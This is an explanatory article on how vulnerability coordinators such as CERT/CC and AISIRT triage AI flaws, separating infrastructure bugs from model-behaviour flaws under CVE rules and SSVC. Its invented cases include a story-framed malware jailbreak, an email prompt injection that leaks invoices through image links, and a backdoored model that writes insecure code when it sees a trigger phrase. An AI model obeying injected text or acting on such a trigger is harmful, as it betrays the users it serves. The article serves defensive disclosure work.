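# Software Bugs and Model-Behaviour Flaws in AI Systems: How Vulnerability Coordinators Triage Them

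## What vulnerability coordinators do, and the two kinds of AI flaw they receive

A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) handles attacks on computer systems and the weaknesses that make them possible. Companies and universities run CSIRTs, and many governments run a national one. Some CSIRTs also act as coordinators. When someone finds a security weakness in a product, a coordinator passes the report to the vendor, helps the finder and vendor agree on what to do, and arranges public disclosure, usually once a remedy exists. Finders often manage without a coordinator, but they tend to want one when a vendor does not respond or when the same weakness affects many vendors' products.

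The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. It opened in 1988 as the world's first computer security incident response team (CSIRT), according to the university's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*.

Coordinators now receive reports about AI systems as well as ordinary software. Some of the AI reports describe an infrastructure flaw, which is a conventional bug in the hardware or software that runs a model. Others describe a model-behaviour flaw, which is a problem in how a trained model responds to inputs that can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Coordinators developed their procedures for conventional bugs, and those procedures still shape how they handle both kinds of report.

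### How a case runs

The usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which vendors are told first and given time for a fix before the flaw is published. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) reduces this to two questions, what to do with the knowledge and whom else to tell, which a finder asks repeatedly until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

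A case starts when the finder sends the coordinator a description of the product, the weakness and the way to trigger it. CERT/CC handles its cases in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where the finder, vendors and analysts can discuss a case. An analyst then validates the report by checking whether the weakness is real, whether it matters for security and whether someone has already reported it. Where possible, the analyst reproduces the problem, but a coordinator without the product may have to rely on the vendor for that.

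Finding the vendors can take longer than all the earlier steps. A bug in a popular software library may affect any product built with that library, and no complete public list of those products exists. Once the coordinator has reached the vendors, the vendors write and test a fix while everyone involved keeps the details private for an agreed period, called an embargo. How fast the fix reaches users depends a good deal on the product. CERT/CC observes that online services can often update most customers quickly, whereas an internet-connected device may need new firmware or even physical replacement.

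The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, the CVE ID, so that people in different organisations know they mean the same problem. CVE-2004-2761, for instance, concerns a cryptographic algorithm that faster computers made insecure. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs, each within a stated scope. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, but coordinators and national CSIRTs can also be CNAs.

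The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, the first chance to assign an ID. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the ID. If the flaw is still private and the CNA replies that it is not a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute.

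Publication comes last. CERT/CC issues a vulnerability note, a public advisory with a number beginning VU#, which usually lists each vendor's status. The CNA must publish its CVE record within 72 hours of making the ID public. Users still have to install the fix, which can take far longer than writing it.

This procedure assumes that a flaw has a cause someone can locate, an owner who can act on it, a set of affected versions, and a fix. The CVE rules are based on the same assumptions. A record must name at least one affected product, with details such as supplier, version and date, and should identify the vulnerable component precisely enough to distinguish the flaw from similar ones. It should also list the fixed versions. The way vulnerabilities are counted also depends on fixes, because CNAs should give two problems separate IDs when a vendor could fix each one independently. A CNA should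 assign an ID even if no fix exists yet, but someone has to be able to imagine what a fix would look like.

### From the chip to the model

Following one question through an AI system shows where those four assumptions might fail. A customer types the question into a company's help-desk chatbot. The chatbot, an application written by the company or a supplier, adds its own instructions and perhaps some documents, then sends all the text to an inference server. An inference server, such as vLLM or SGLang, is software that keeps a trained model loaded and answers requests to it, often from many users at once. It uses a library such as PyTorch for the arithmetic. The library passes the work through a driver to a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel.

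The GPU runs calculations using the trained model, which is essentially a huge collection of numbers. A training process, not a programmer, set these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs came close to what its developers wanted. Engineers can read and correct the surrounding software, which is ordinary code, but the numbers aren't labelled to show which ones make the model polite or make it refuse a dangerous request.

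Unsafe loading of model files is an example of an infrastructure flaw. Some file formats for trained models can carry program code along with the numbers, and a library that opens such a file without proper checks will run whatever code an attacker has put there. The library's maintainers can find the loading routine, correct it and tell users which versions to replace.

In one example of a model-behaviour flaw, a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malicious software, but the model writes it when a user asks for it as a prop in a short story. All the underlying software has worked as intended, and further training might make the model refuse this request but not a similar request with a different story.

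A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is a related problem, in which a model treats text as instructions even though its source has no authority to instruct the model. For example, a web page or an email might contain a line telling the chatbot to forward the user's files. Whether any files are sent depends on what the application lets the model do, so a report of prompt injection can also involve a software weakness.

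CERT/CC met this difficulty before chatbots made it familiar. Its vulnerability note VU#425163 covers all classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories, such as pictures by animal) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can alter an input so that such a classifier puts it in the wrong category. *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes CERT/CC's difficulty in deciding whom to contact. The researchers who defined the algorithm could write another paper, but that would not fix systems already in use. The developers who had built products on the algorithm were a better choice, but CERT/CC could not easily identify them or even tell whether a given product contained such a model. It concluded that the usual arrangement, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some AI flaws.

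### What counts as a vulnerability

Whether a jailbreak belongs in this system depends partly on how "vulnerability" is defined. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The definition does not mention code. If a developer has a policy that its model will not write malicious software, and a certain phrasing gets the model to write some, the model's behaviour has allowed a violation of that policy. A sceptic could object that a rule about acceptable content is not a *security* policy. That objection seems fair for a rude poem but weaker for malicious software, and the word "implicit" leaves analysts plenty of room for judgement.

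The CVE Program used to have a narrower definition of a vulnerability, which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee quoted in their 2024 paper *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. It required a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component, and harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that secrets leak, data change without permission, or a system stops working. Our short-story jailbreak doesn't meet that definition, because no component is broken in the ordinary sense and the user has not read anyone's secrets or taken anything offline. Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process for such cases and used "flaw" to mean unexpected model behaviour.

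The wording has since moved closer to CERT/CC's. By August 2024 the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) contained a two-part definition, which the 2026 version keeps. One part still refers to an exploitable weakness in a product and harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other is nearly word for word CERT/CC's. Because only a semicolon joins them, a reader can take them as alternative tests or as two statements of the same test, and whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability could depend on which reading is used.

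The rules around the definition matter more in practice. Under the rules in force since August 2026, CNAs should not count a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. This provision does not mention jailbreaks, but a CNA could reasonably treat a model's training to refuse as such a technique, since no developer expects it to work every time. The 2024 rules had a different exception, for a product that explicitly claims to detect a particular pattern and then misses it, which was arguably more favourable to a finder who could point to such a claim.

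Other rules favour assignment. CNAs must not base their decision solely on the fact that the technology is AI. If the supplier recognises a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree, and a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign the ID. Even so, a jailbreak can meet CERT/CC's definition without receiving a CVE ID, and the outcome depends largely on who decides. If the model's developer is a CNA, the developer will usually decide first.

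The CVE Program has also found this difficult. Its AI working group surveyed members on which cases deserved an ID and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, January 2025). The group also drafted a playbook for vendors, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record its view that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The chipmaker NVIDIA goes further, holding that a model's statistical behaviours are not vulnerabilities by CVE's definition.

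Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. Conventional flaws in the AI supply chain made up about 1.05% of entries (roughly 1,300), and attacks on the models' own workings made up about 0.52% (roughly 670). Model-behaviour flaws do get CVE IDs, but about half as many as the conventional ones. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* searched CVE entries for the names of AI products and concepts and counted 330 AI-related entries in 2025, up from 168 in 2024, but it cautions that CVE data does not capture jailbreaking. Neither count is a good guide to what finders submit, because both omit reports that never received an ID.

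### A response team for AI

In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) set up the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which draws on security and machine learning specialists from across the university. The team began partial operation in August and full operation in October, and the SEI announced it publicly on 28 November. According to the announcement, its work ranges from commercial and lifestyle products to critical infrastructure, with defence and national security among its chief concerns.

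Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, described its scope at the 2024 RSA security conference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024) reports that she included traditional software vulnerabilities, machine-learning weaknesses that an adversary can exploit, and flaws that allow a joint attack on both. She and her colleague Gregory Touhill discussed both threats to chatbots and GPU code that leaks memory. One of their lessons from the first six months was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", which sounds like a case for treating them all alike. Another was that the complexity of AI systems makes triage and diagnosis harder.

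From AISIRT's start, Carnegie Mellon University directed people who found AI flaws to the web form that CERT/CC already used for software. A second route opened in 2026 with Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), an open-source site where anyone can fill in a standard, machine-readable report and choose who receives it. VINCE is one of the possible destinations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC and AISIRT staff review the reports sent to VINCE and, where they see reason to, arrange disclosure with the developers and vendors concerned. The staff can also issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes. In support of this arrangement, McIlvenny argues that finders often tell a single vendor without checking whether other products have the same weakness.

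Finders with a jailbreak may have another reason to go to a coordinator. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that AI vendors' policies put traditional security flaws in scope 90% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27% of the time. If a vendor turns a finder away, the finder can still send the report to CERT/CC. There it joins the same queue as reports of library bugs, and an analyst has to work out what kind of flaw it describes.

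## Sorting an incoming report by where the fault lies

Finders usually describe the harm they saw, such as private text appearing on someone else's screen, a server running a stranger's program, or a chatbot explaining how to write malicious software. The analyst has to work back to the cause, because the cause determines who can fix the problem. The wording of a report is only a weak clue, since "the AI leaked my data" could describe a fault in a chip, a web application or a model.

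Coordinators can do most of this sorting with two thought experiments. The method comes from reasoning, not from any coordinator's official rules, though some of those rules lead to similar conclusions.

### Two tests

In what we can call the hostile-output test, the analyst treats everything the model wrote as if an attacker had written it. If harm results because some code trusted that text, the report describes an infrastructure flaw. Programmers have long had to assume that text from strangers may be malicious, and a careful program checks such text before putting it into a command, a database query or a web page. A model's output needs the same checks, because the model can repeat text or follow instructions from any web page or email it has read. Bugs that do harm whatever the model writes, or before it has written anything, are also infrastructure flaws.

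In the sound-software test, the analyst imagines that all the code around the model is correct, so that it keeps users' data apart, checks permissions and treats the model's output as untrusted. If the output alone would still breach a policy, the report describes a model-behaviour flaw.

If the answer to both questions is yes, the report is mixed, meaning that a model's behaviour and a software weakness together produce the harm. If both answers are no, it is often because someone configured a product badly or misunderstood it, or because the harm never happened.

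Each test gives silly answers if taken too literally. An AI agent is a program that lets a model choose and carry out actions, so an attacker who wrote an agent's output could always make it do something. If that were enough for a yes, every agent would count as a software flaw. The analyst should therefore be able to name a check that the code could reasonably have made and didn't, such as asking the user before sending a file to a new address. The sound-software test can fail in the opposite direction. If "correct" software had to recognise and block every harmful sentence, no model would ever be at fault. "Correct" has to mean that the software does its ordinary job, which doesn't include judging what a paragraph means. The analyst also has to name the policy that the output breaches. For example, a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong probably hasn't violated a security policy.

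### Five invented reports

| Report | Harm if an attacker wrote the output? | Breach even with sound software? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPU exposes one user's data to another | Yes, whatever the output | No | Infrastructure flaw |
| A model file runs code when a library opens it | Yes, before any output | No | Infrastructure flaw |
| A chatbot writes malicious software as part of a story | No | Yes | Model-behaviour flaw |
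| An email makes an assistant leak invoices | Yes | Yes, if the developer forbids obeying strangers | Mixed report |
| An altered model writes unsafe code when it sees a trigger phrase | Usually no | Yes | Model-behaviour flaw, with a remedy like a software fix |

In the GPU report, a program reads data that another customer's model left behind in the chip's memory. The leak would remain even if that model were replaced with one that produces random letters. Code that clears the memory between users would stop it.

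When a malicious model file causes harm while a library is loading it, the fault lies in the library, not in the model's behaviour, because the model has not yet produced any output. These reports are easy to misclassify because the malicious content is in a model file. The inference server SGLang has had a flaw that a malicious model file could trigger, and NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* likewise assigns this kind of bug to the loading software.

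The jailbreak, by contrast, exposes a flaw in the model's behaviour. The model broke the developer's policy against producing malicious programs, but the chat page shows the program as text and nothing runs it, so the software is unaffected, whoever wrote it. If the chat page inserted the model's output into its own code without checking it, the same text could run in the user's browser, and the report would also contain a software flaw.

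In the email report, a stranger sends a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to copy recent invoices into the web address of an image. The mail program automatically loads any image the assistant mentions, and the request for this one sends the invoices to the stranger's server. An attacker who could write the assistant's output directly could do the same, so the mail program is at fault. A sound mail program would not have leaked the invoices, but the model would still have obeyed someone with no authority to instruct it. A GitLab vulnerability record republished by CIRCL, a response team in Luxembourg, describes a similar attack on a real product, using prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). The analyst can decide later how to split such a case, but should record both faults at the start.

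### Why poisoned weights are hard to place

In the last invented report, an attacker publishes an altered copy of a popular coding model. It writes good code until a certain phrase appears in the request, then writes code with a hidden security hole. The software that loads and runs the model works properly, but correct software cannot make this model's answers safe. The fault is in the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so under the two tests this is a model-behaviour flaw.

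But unlike a jailbreak, this flaw sits in a specific file, which anyone can recognise by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Investigators may be able to trace who uploaded it and when. Users can replace it with the original, and nobody has to work out which of the model's billions of numbers the attacker changed. A coordinator can warn people about the file much as they would about a bad version of a library.

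Under the CVE Program's current rules, a CNA may count a product that someone has modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, such as one with a backdoor or trojan horse, but it must not count general-purpose code that was malicious by design. An altered copy of a legitimate model seems to qualify, but a model that criminals built from scratch to write malicious software probably doesn't. NVIDIA opposes CVE IDs for models in general but makes a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights because they are a "discrete, trackable artifact".

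Sorting a report also depends on how the attacker got in. In 2023 Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* separated "model poisoning", in which someone tampers with the model's design, training code or training settings, from "data poisoning", in which someone changes the training data before the model is trained on it. In both cases the finder must show that the poisoning affected the finished model. But if the attacker overwrites the stored weights, Microsoft treats the case as ordinary tampering. A software flaw can therefore lie behind a report of poisoned weights, so it's worth asking how the attacker was able to write to the file.

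The comparison with a bad library version also holds only if a clean copy exists. If the attacker instead planted misleading pages on the web and several developers collected them as training data, there might be no unpoisoned version to return to, and each developer would have to find the bad data and retrain. That case would be much closer to a jailbreak in practice, even though an attacker caused it deliberately.

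### Where written rules draw the line

One provision of the CVE rules comes close to the hostile-output test, though the rules contain no sorting test for AI. It covers a product that is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, the CNA must give each known vulnerable implementation its own CVE ID. If there is no secure way, a single ID covers the problem. For prompt injection, the question is whether an application can use the model safely, for example by limiting what the model's output can trigger. If it can, each application that fails to do so has its own vulnerability. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate IDs, so doubtful cases lean towards placing the fault in the applications.

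Under the rules, CNAs should also count a default setting as a vulnerability if its security behaviour is surprising or poorly documented. A default that lets an agent run any command without asking might qualify, even if the agent's model behaves no worse than its competitors. A CNA may decide otherwise if the default is well documented and widely known.

The rules are less helpful for a pure jailbreak. Conditions with no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities, but the examples of impact include "another violation of security policy", so the analyst must still decide what a security policy is. The analyst may then reject the report under the exclusion for bypasses of imperfect detection techniques.

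OpenAI (2025) has a more direct policy for assigning CVE IDs, dated 20 November 2025. It covers technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, distributed software or data. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other problems of model behaviour or content, which OpenAI directs finders to report through separate channels. The two tests divide reports in roughly the same way.

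The same policy also distinguishes flaws by where the software runs. OpenAI generally assigns IDs for software that it distributes, but not for problems on its own servers. An inference-server bug at OpenAI and a jailbreak of its chatbot could thus both end up without an ID, for different reasons. The argument for excluding server problems is that users have nothing to install once the company has fixed its own machines. The CVE rules partly support this, since they recommend an ID when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. But they also recommend one when a vulnerability could cause significant harm, and they forbid CNAs to refuse an ID solely because a product runs in the cloud. Amazon, by contrast, published a CVE record in November 2026 for a flaw in its hosted coding service Kiro Web, even though it told customers that they didn't need to do anything.

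In 2023, Microsoft judged prompt injection by its effect. It counted an injection as a vulnerability only if the injected text substantially changed the model's behaviour, such as by making it perform a completely different task. Adding irrelevant information didn't qualify. Even a substantial change was out of scope if only the attacker saw the result. For altered inputs that fool a model, Microsoft required the finder to show a change to a valid input that consistently produced wrong answers and had a security impact.

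In its current classification, Microsoft ties prompt injection to "a specific security impact". An injection that lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, is critical if the victim doesn't have to click anything and important if the victim does. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately, under headings such as hate speech, self-harm and malicious uses, and decides only whether a report is in scope, without rating its severity. The email report could therefore receive the highest severity rating while the jailbreak received none. The missing rating doesn't mean that Microsoft considers the jailbreak harmless.

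Microsoft's categories also show why coordinators can't classify a report by its symptom alone. If an attacker copies a model's weights from badly configured storage, Microsoft files the case under ordinary information disclosure. If the attacker reconstructs the model by studying its answers, the case is "model theft", one of the AI-specific types. The attacker ends up with much the same thing, but an administrator can fix the first problem by correcting a setting, while the second arises through the model's normal interface.

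Organisations disagree about some cases, and their rules change. One example is the extraction of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Microsoft listed this as a vulnerability type in 2023 but now says that it is not a vulnerability. In November 2026, however, the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE ID to a flaw that let logged-in users of OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, read its system prompt. Many vendors offer no rule to follow. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* found that only 18% of the 264 vendors it examined explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

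### Labelling the root cause

A CVE record must state the type or cause of the vulnerability, and CNAs should take the label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of weakness. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's instructions. The catalogue lists it under CWE-77, the long-standing entry for command injection.

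CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* is narrower than prompt injection in general. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind most chatbots.) Under the entry's guidance, analysts should make sure that the weakness lies in how the product constructs the prompt. If the main concern is jailbreaking, or text from a third-party source that the product shouldn't have trusted, the root cause may belong under another entry. The email report might therefore need a different label, although most people would call it prompt injection. The entry does not completely separate product faults from model faults, because it also lists inadequate training among the ways to introduce the weakness.

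Some records identify a faulty piece of code. The record for the coding tool DeepSeek-Reasonix names one function in one file, and version 2.53.0 fixes it. In Vikunja, a task manager, project members could write titles that the software copied word for word into a coding agent's instructions. Both cases are prompt injection and have a fixed version. They also show a limit of the hostile-output test, which can reveal that the software is at fault without revealing where to repair it. Both records place the fault in what went into the model, not in what the software did with the answer.

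The Kiro Web record is harder to sort. It carries both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, the label for operating-system command injection, and describes an attack that works when an agent repeats malicious content to the user. The attack depends on certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. On the two tests, this looks like an infrastructure flaw that only some models trigger, rather than a mixed report. Repeating some text is unlikely to breach a policy by itself, and the repetition would have done nothing if the software had cleaned the text properly.

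Labels can also be wrong. In early December 2026 only 32 records carried CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, and one of them concerned IBM i, an operating system for business computers. Its description mentions no model or prompt. The flaw is an unqualified library call, which means that the system doesn't specify exactly where to find the code it needs and can load an attacker's code instead. IBM probably meant CWE-427, which covers that problem and differs by one digit. Because of the error, the flaw appears in searches for the prompt injection label and is missing from searches for CWE-427.

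An analyst can't tell from a CWE label such as "command injection" whether a model was involved, so even correct labels aren't enough to sort reports. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 99 CWE labels. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. It found no weakness specific to language models. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separated the cases in which a model's output or interpretation affects what an application does next. Those cases had a significantly different mix of labels from other flaws in LLM software, and a much larger share of them were critical. The two findings are compatible, because a program that runs a model's output as a command has an ordinary injection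 bug with a familiar label, but the attacker reaches it by a new route.

### How reliably can anyone draw the line?

Maugeri's study attempted this sorting on about 128,000 CVE records. It used AI agents in an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The agents classified each record as non-AI, AI supply chain (the conventional flaws) or adversarial AI (the attacks on models). The system then matched the adversarial cases to a list of attack types from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

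The study shows that software can sort a very large collection this way, but it is weaker evidence that the sorting is reliable. Roughly 126,000 records went into the non-AI category. If the agents had misread one in 200 of these as adversarial, they would have created about 630 false cases, almost as many as the adversarial category contains. The three categories also have no place for a mixed report, so the email case would have to go into only one of them. Maugeri recommends more detailed CVE records and the use of outside material such as full advisories, which suggests that a short description often isn't enough to identify the cause.

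Other counts differ widely from Maugeri's. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified only one CVE entry, as of September 2022, that discussed a vulnerability in a machine-learning model, a way to copy Proofpoint's spam filter and so get past it. Maugeri's adversarial category holds about 670. Much of that gap could be real growth, since Maugeri saw more of these disclosures from 2024, but a broader definition may account for some of it. Definitions clearly affect the supply-chain counts. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 6,086 AI-related CVEs but placed only 114 under "AI supply chain", while Maugeri's much smaller AI total includes over 1,300 supply-chain CVEs. Trend Micro used the term for things like package managers and model registries, and put the rest under other headings.

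Human experts haven't agreed on where to draw the line either. The CVE Program's AI working group got mixed answers to its survey on which cases deserve an ID, and the CVE Board (2025) recorded that the group was still trying to clarify the difference between a model, a system, an architecture and a parameter. People who use those words differently will disagree about where a fault lies even if they agree on the facts. A coordinator would do better to record the answer to each test, with a sentence of reasoning, than only the final category, so that a colleague can see which assumption to challenge.

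### Common errors and their later signs

Sorting a report wrongly wastes time that coordinators may not have. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Daniel Larson of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that reports from AI tools were becoming harder to route, and that organisations often had to decide on CVE IDs with incomplete technical information. Coordinators sometimes can't avoid a wrong first guess, so it helps to know which signs of the mistake to look for a few weeks later.

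One mistake is to send an infrastructure flaw to a model-safety team because the product involves AI. The team may retrain or even replace the model, but the finder's demonstration will still work. Meanwhile, other companies that use the same faulty library haven't been told about the flaw.

When an analyst treats a jailbreak as a software bug, the vendor may block the reported wording, announce a fixed version and close the case. Then someone rephrases the request and the model complies again. By that time, the public record may list a version as fixed even though it still has the flaw.

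Analysts may be tempted to stop at the first cause they find in a mixed report. In the email example, the model's developer might train it to ignore the hidden instruction, but an attacker could get past the training with different wording and still leak the invoices because the mail program loads every image. If only the mail program's vendor makes a repair, the assistant may keep obeying strangers and leak the invoices through a calendar invitation. When a leak returns by a new route after a genuine fix, analysts have good reason to run both tests again.

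An analyst can also wrongly conclude that a flaw isn't in software because the vendor declined to assign it an ID. If OpenAI declines to assign an ID to a server bug, for example, that is weak evidence about whether the bug is in software. The analyst may discover the mistake when another company finds the same bug in an open-source component that both companies run.

When coordinators file a report of poisoned weights as an ordinary jailbreak, the weights tend to reappear under other names, because people copy and adapt popular models and nobody has told them to discard the altered file. A sign of this is that the same unusual trigger phrase works in several supposedly unrelated models.

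Finally, some reports rest entirely on a chatbot's output about itself. A finder may submit a convincing but fictitious list of confidential files that the model generated. The coordinator can ask again in a fresh conversation, which often produces a different list, and check the server's logs to see whether the model ever opened a file.

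## Deciding whether to take the case when reports outnumber staff

Once an analyst has worked out roughly where a fault lies, the coordinator has to decide whether to take the case, because limited staff can't handle every one. CERT/CC makes this decision using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a set of decision trees that turn a few facts about a vulnerability into a recommended action. Vendors and users of software have their own trees because they face different decisions.

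CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* describes the coordinator's decision tree, which has three outcomes. If CERT/CC declines a report, it takes no action, although it may suggest that the finder contact the vendor, or publish if the vendor doesn't respond. If it tracks a report, it watches for changes without stepping in. If it coordinates, it might reproduce the flaw, notify vendors and lead the case through to publication, or it might only give advice or draw attention to someone else's advisory. Other coordinators can adapt the tree, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has done.

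### The seven decision points

The analyst must decide whether a report is in scope before using the decision tree. As CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* explains, a report can be credible and still fall outside a coordinator's mission. A national CSIRT that covers only attacks on computer systems could therefore decline a jailbreak report without considering any of the decision points.

The analyst starts the decision tree by checking whether a usable description of the flaw is already public and whether the finder has made a good-faith effort to contact the supplier (SSVC's word for the vendor). CERT/CC normally declines a report if such a description is already public or the finder hasn't tried to contact any supplier. It makes an exception when a flaw involves multiple suppliers, is extremely useful to attackers and could significantly harm public safety.

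The analyst then judges whether the report is credible, presuming at first that it is, because CERT/CC would rather do some extra work on a bad report than reject a good one. Confirmation by the vendor, or by an analyst who is neither the vendor nor the finder, can be enough to establish credibility. Without confirmation, the analyst weighs good signs, such as clear steps to reproduce the flaw, against bad ones, such as vague claims or pages of raw output from a testing tool.

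Two decision points concern the suppliers. CERT/CC is more likely to help when several suppliers are responsible for the vulnerable component, because such cases quickly become complicated, and less likely to help when the suppliers are already working with the finder.

The remaining two factors concern harm. Utility describes how much an attacker gains for the effort. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* bases it on whether an attacker can reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them, and whether each affected system is rich in resources. A flaw is "laborious" if neither is true, "efficient" if one is, and "super effective" if both are. Public safety impact is "significant" if the flaw could cause a major injury, losses likely to bankrupt several people, or other harm above the lowest listed level, and "minimal" otherwise.

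CERT/CC publishes an outcome for each of the 192 combinations of values. Of these, 150 lead to decline, 15 to track and 27 to coordinate. These aren't acceptance rates, because real reports don't fall evenly across the combinations. In many cases, a supplier's silence matters more than how dangerous the flaw is. When a report is credible and unpublished and its finder has contacted the supplier, 11 of the 12 remaining combinations lead to coordinate if the supplier is unresponsive. If the supplier is active, only two do, and both require multiple suppliers and super effective utility.

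The table also departs from CERT/CC's written rule of declining reports that aren't credible. A non-credible report still gets a "coordinate" decision if it involves multiple suppliers, super effective utility and a significant public safety impact, and some less alarming combinations get "track". Presumably CERT/CC would rather check an alarming claim than dismiss it.

### A GPU leak and a jailbreak

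The values below are illustrative and don't record any real decision. In the GPU case, a flaw in chips from several makers lets one program read data that another left in memory. In the jailbreak case, the same prompt gets models from several developers to write malware. In both cases, the finder has contacted the suppliers and kept the details private.

| Decision point | GPU leak | Jailbreak | How clear is the jailbreak's value? |
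|---|---|---|---|
| Report public | No | No | Doubtful if a similar prompt is public |
| Supplier contacted | Yes | Yes | Clear |
| Credibility | Credible | Credible | Fairly clear if the analyst can repeat it |
| Number of suppliers | Multiple | Multiple | Doubtful, as the models may share no component |
| Supplier engagement | Active or unresponsive | Active or unresponsive | A guess if a developer replies only to refuse |
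| Utility | Laborious or efficient | Any of the three | A guess |
| Public safety impact | Minimal | Minimal or significant | A guess |
| Outcome | Decline if active, coordinate if unresponsive | Decline, track or coordinate | Depends on the guesses |

The GPU leak is fairly easy to classify. The finder can supply a program that demonstrates it, and the analyst can list the chip makers. Utility takes more thought because the attacker must already be able to run a program on the same chip, which makes full automation doubtful, and a phone holds less of value than a shared server. But rating utility as laborious or efficient leads to the same outcome. Leaked text could embarrass people or cost them money, though that harm probably wouldn't count as significant. The decision then depends on whether the chip makers are working with the finder. If some are and others aren't, the analyst still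 has to pick one value for the whole case.

Even the first gate is hard to apply to the jailbreak, because someone may already have posted the same trick with a different story. If the analyst decides that this makes the flaw public, the report can proceed only if it meets the strict exception.

Credibility is easier to judge, since the analyst can try the prompt several times on each model and record how often it works. Some of CERT/CC's warning signs may still count against the report, such as a dire impact claimed for a trivially found flaw, or uncertainty about what an attacker gains that they didn't already have. A finder can address that uncertainty by showing that the program the model produced works and would otherwise take real skill to write.

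The number of suppliers can be hard to determine because SSVC counts those responsible for "the vulnerable component", and separately trained models may not have one in common. CERT/CC allows the analyst to treat the report as a design weakness in many products or split it into one case per developer. If the developers are active and the jailbreak is "super effective", the outcome for a joint report is "coordinate", whatever the public safety impact. The outcome for separate reports is "track" if the impact is significant and "decline" if it is minimal.

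The supplier engagement categories don't cover a developer that promptly replies that jailbreaks are out of scope. An active supplier answers the finder and takes part in the work, and an unresponsive supplier does neither, but this developer only answers. For an efficient jailbreak with minimal public safety impact, the coordinator would decline the case if it classed the developer as active and coordinate it if it classed the developer as unresponsive.

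Utility is even harder to judge. A script can send the prompt thousands of times, but automation in SSVC also includes finding targets and delivering the attack. Here the attacker is a user of the model, so there may be no victim's computer to find. The servers behind a chatbot are rich in resources, but the jailbreak gives the attacker only text and no control over them. Public safety impact depends on what people later do with that text. If it is malicious software, it could kill someone by shutting down a hospital, or do little because every virus scanner catches it.

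These guesses determine whether the coordinator takes the case. If the developers are active, a jailbreak rated "efficient" leads to "decline" when the public safety impact is minimal and "track" when it is significant. One rated "super effective" leads to "coordinate" in both cases. Two careful analysts could therefore agree on every fact and still reach opposite decisions. A coordinator could reduce this problem by writing down how it interprets each value for jailbreaks. CERT/CC discourages coordinators from changing the decision points, because it wants everyone to share a vocabulary, but it encourages them to choose their own responses.

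### More reports, and more of them plausible

Analysts must make these judgements for a growing number of reports. There were 48,171 CVEs in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By mid-2026, forecasters at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) expected roughly 66,000 for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

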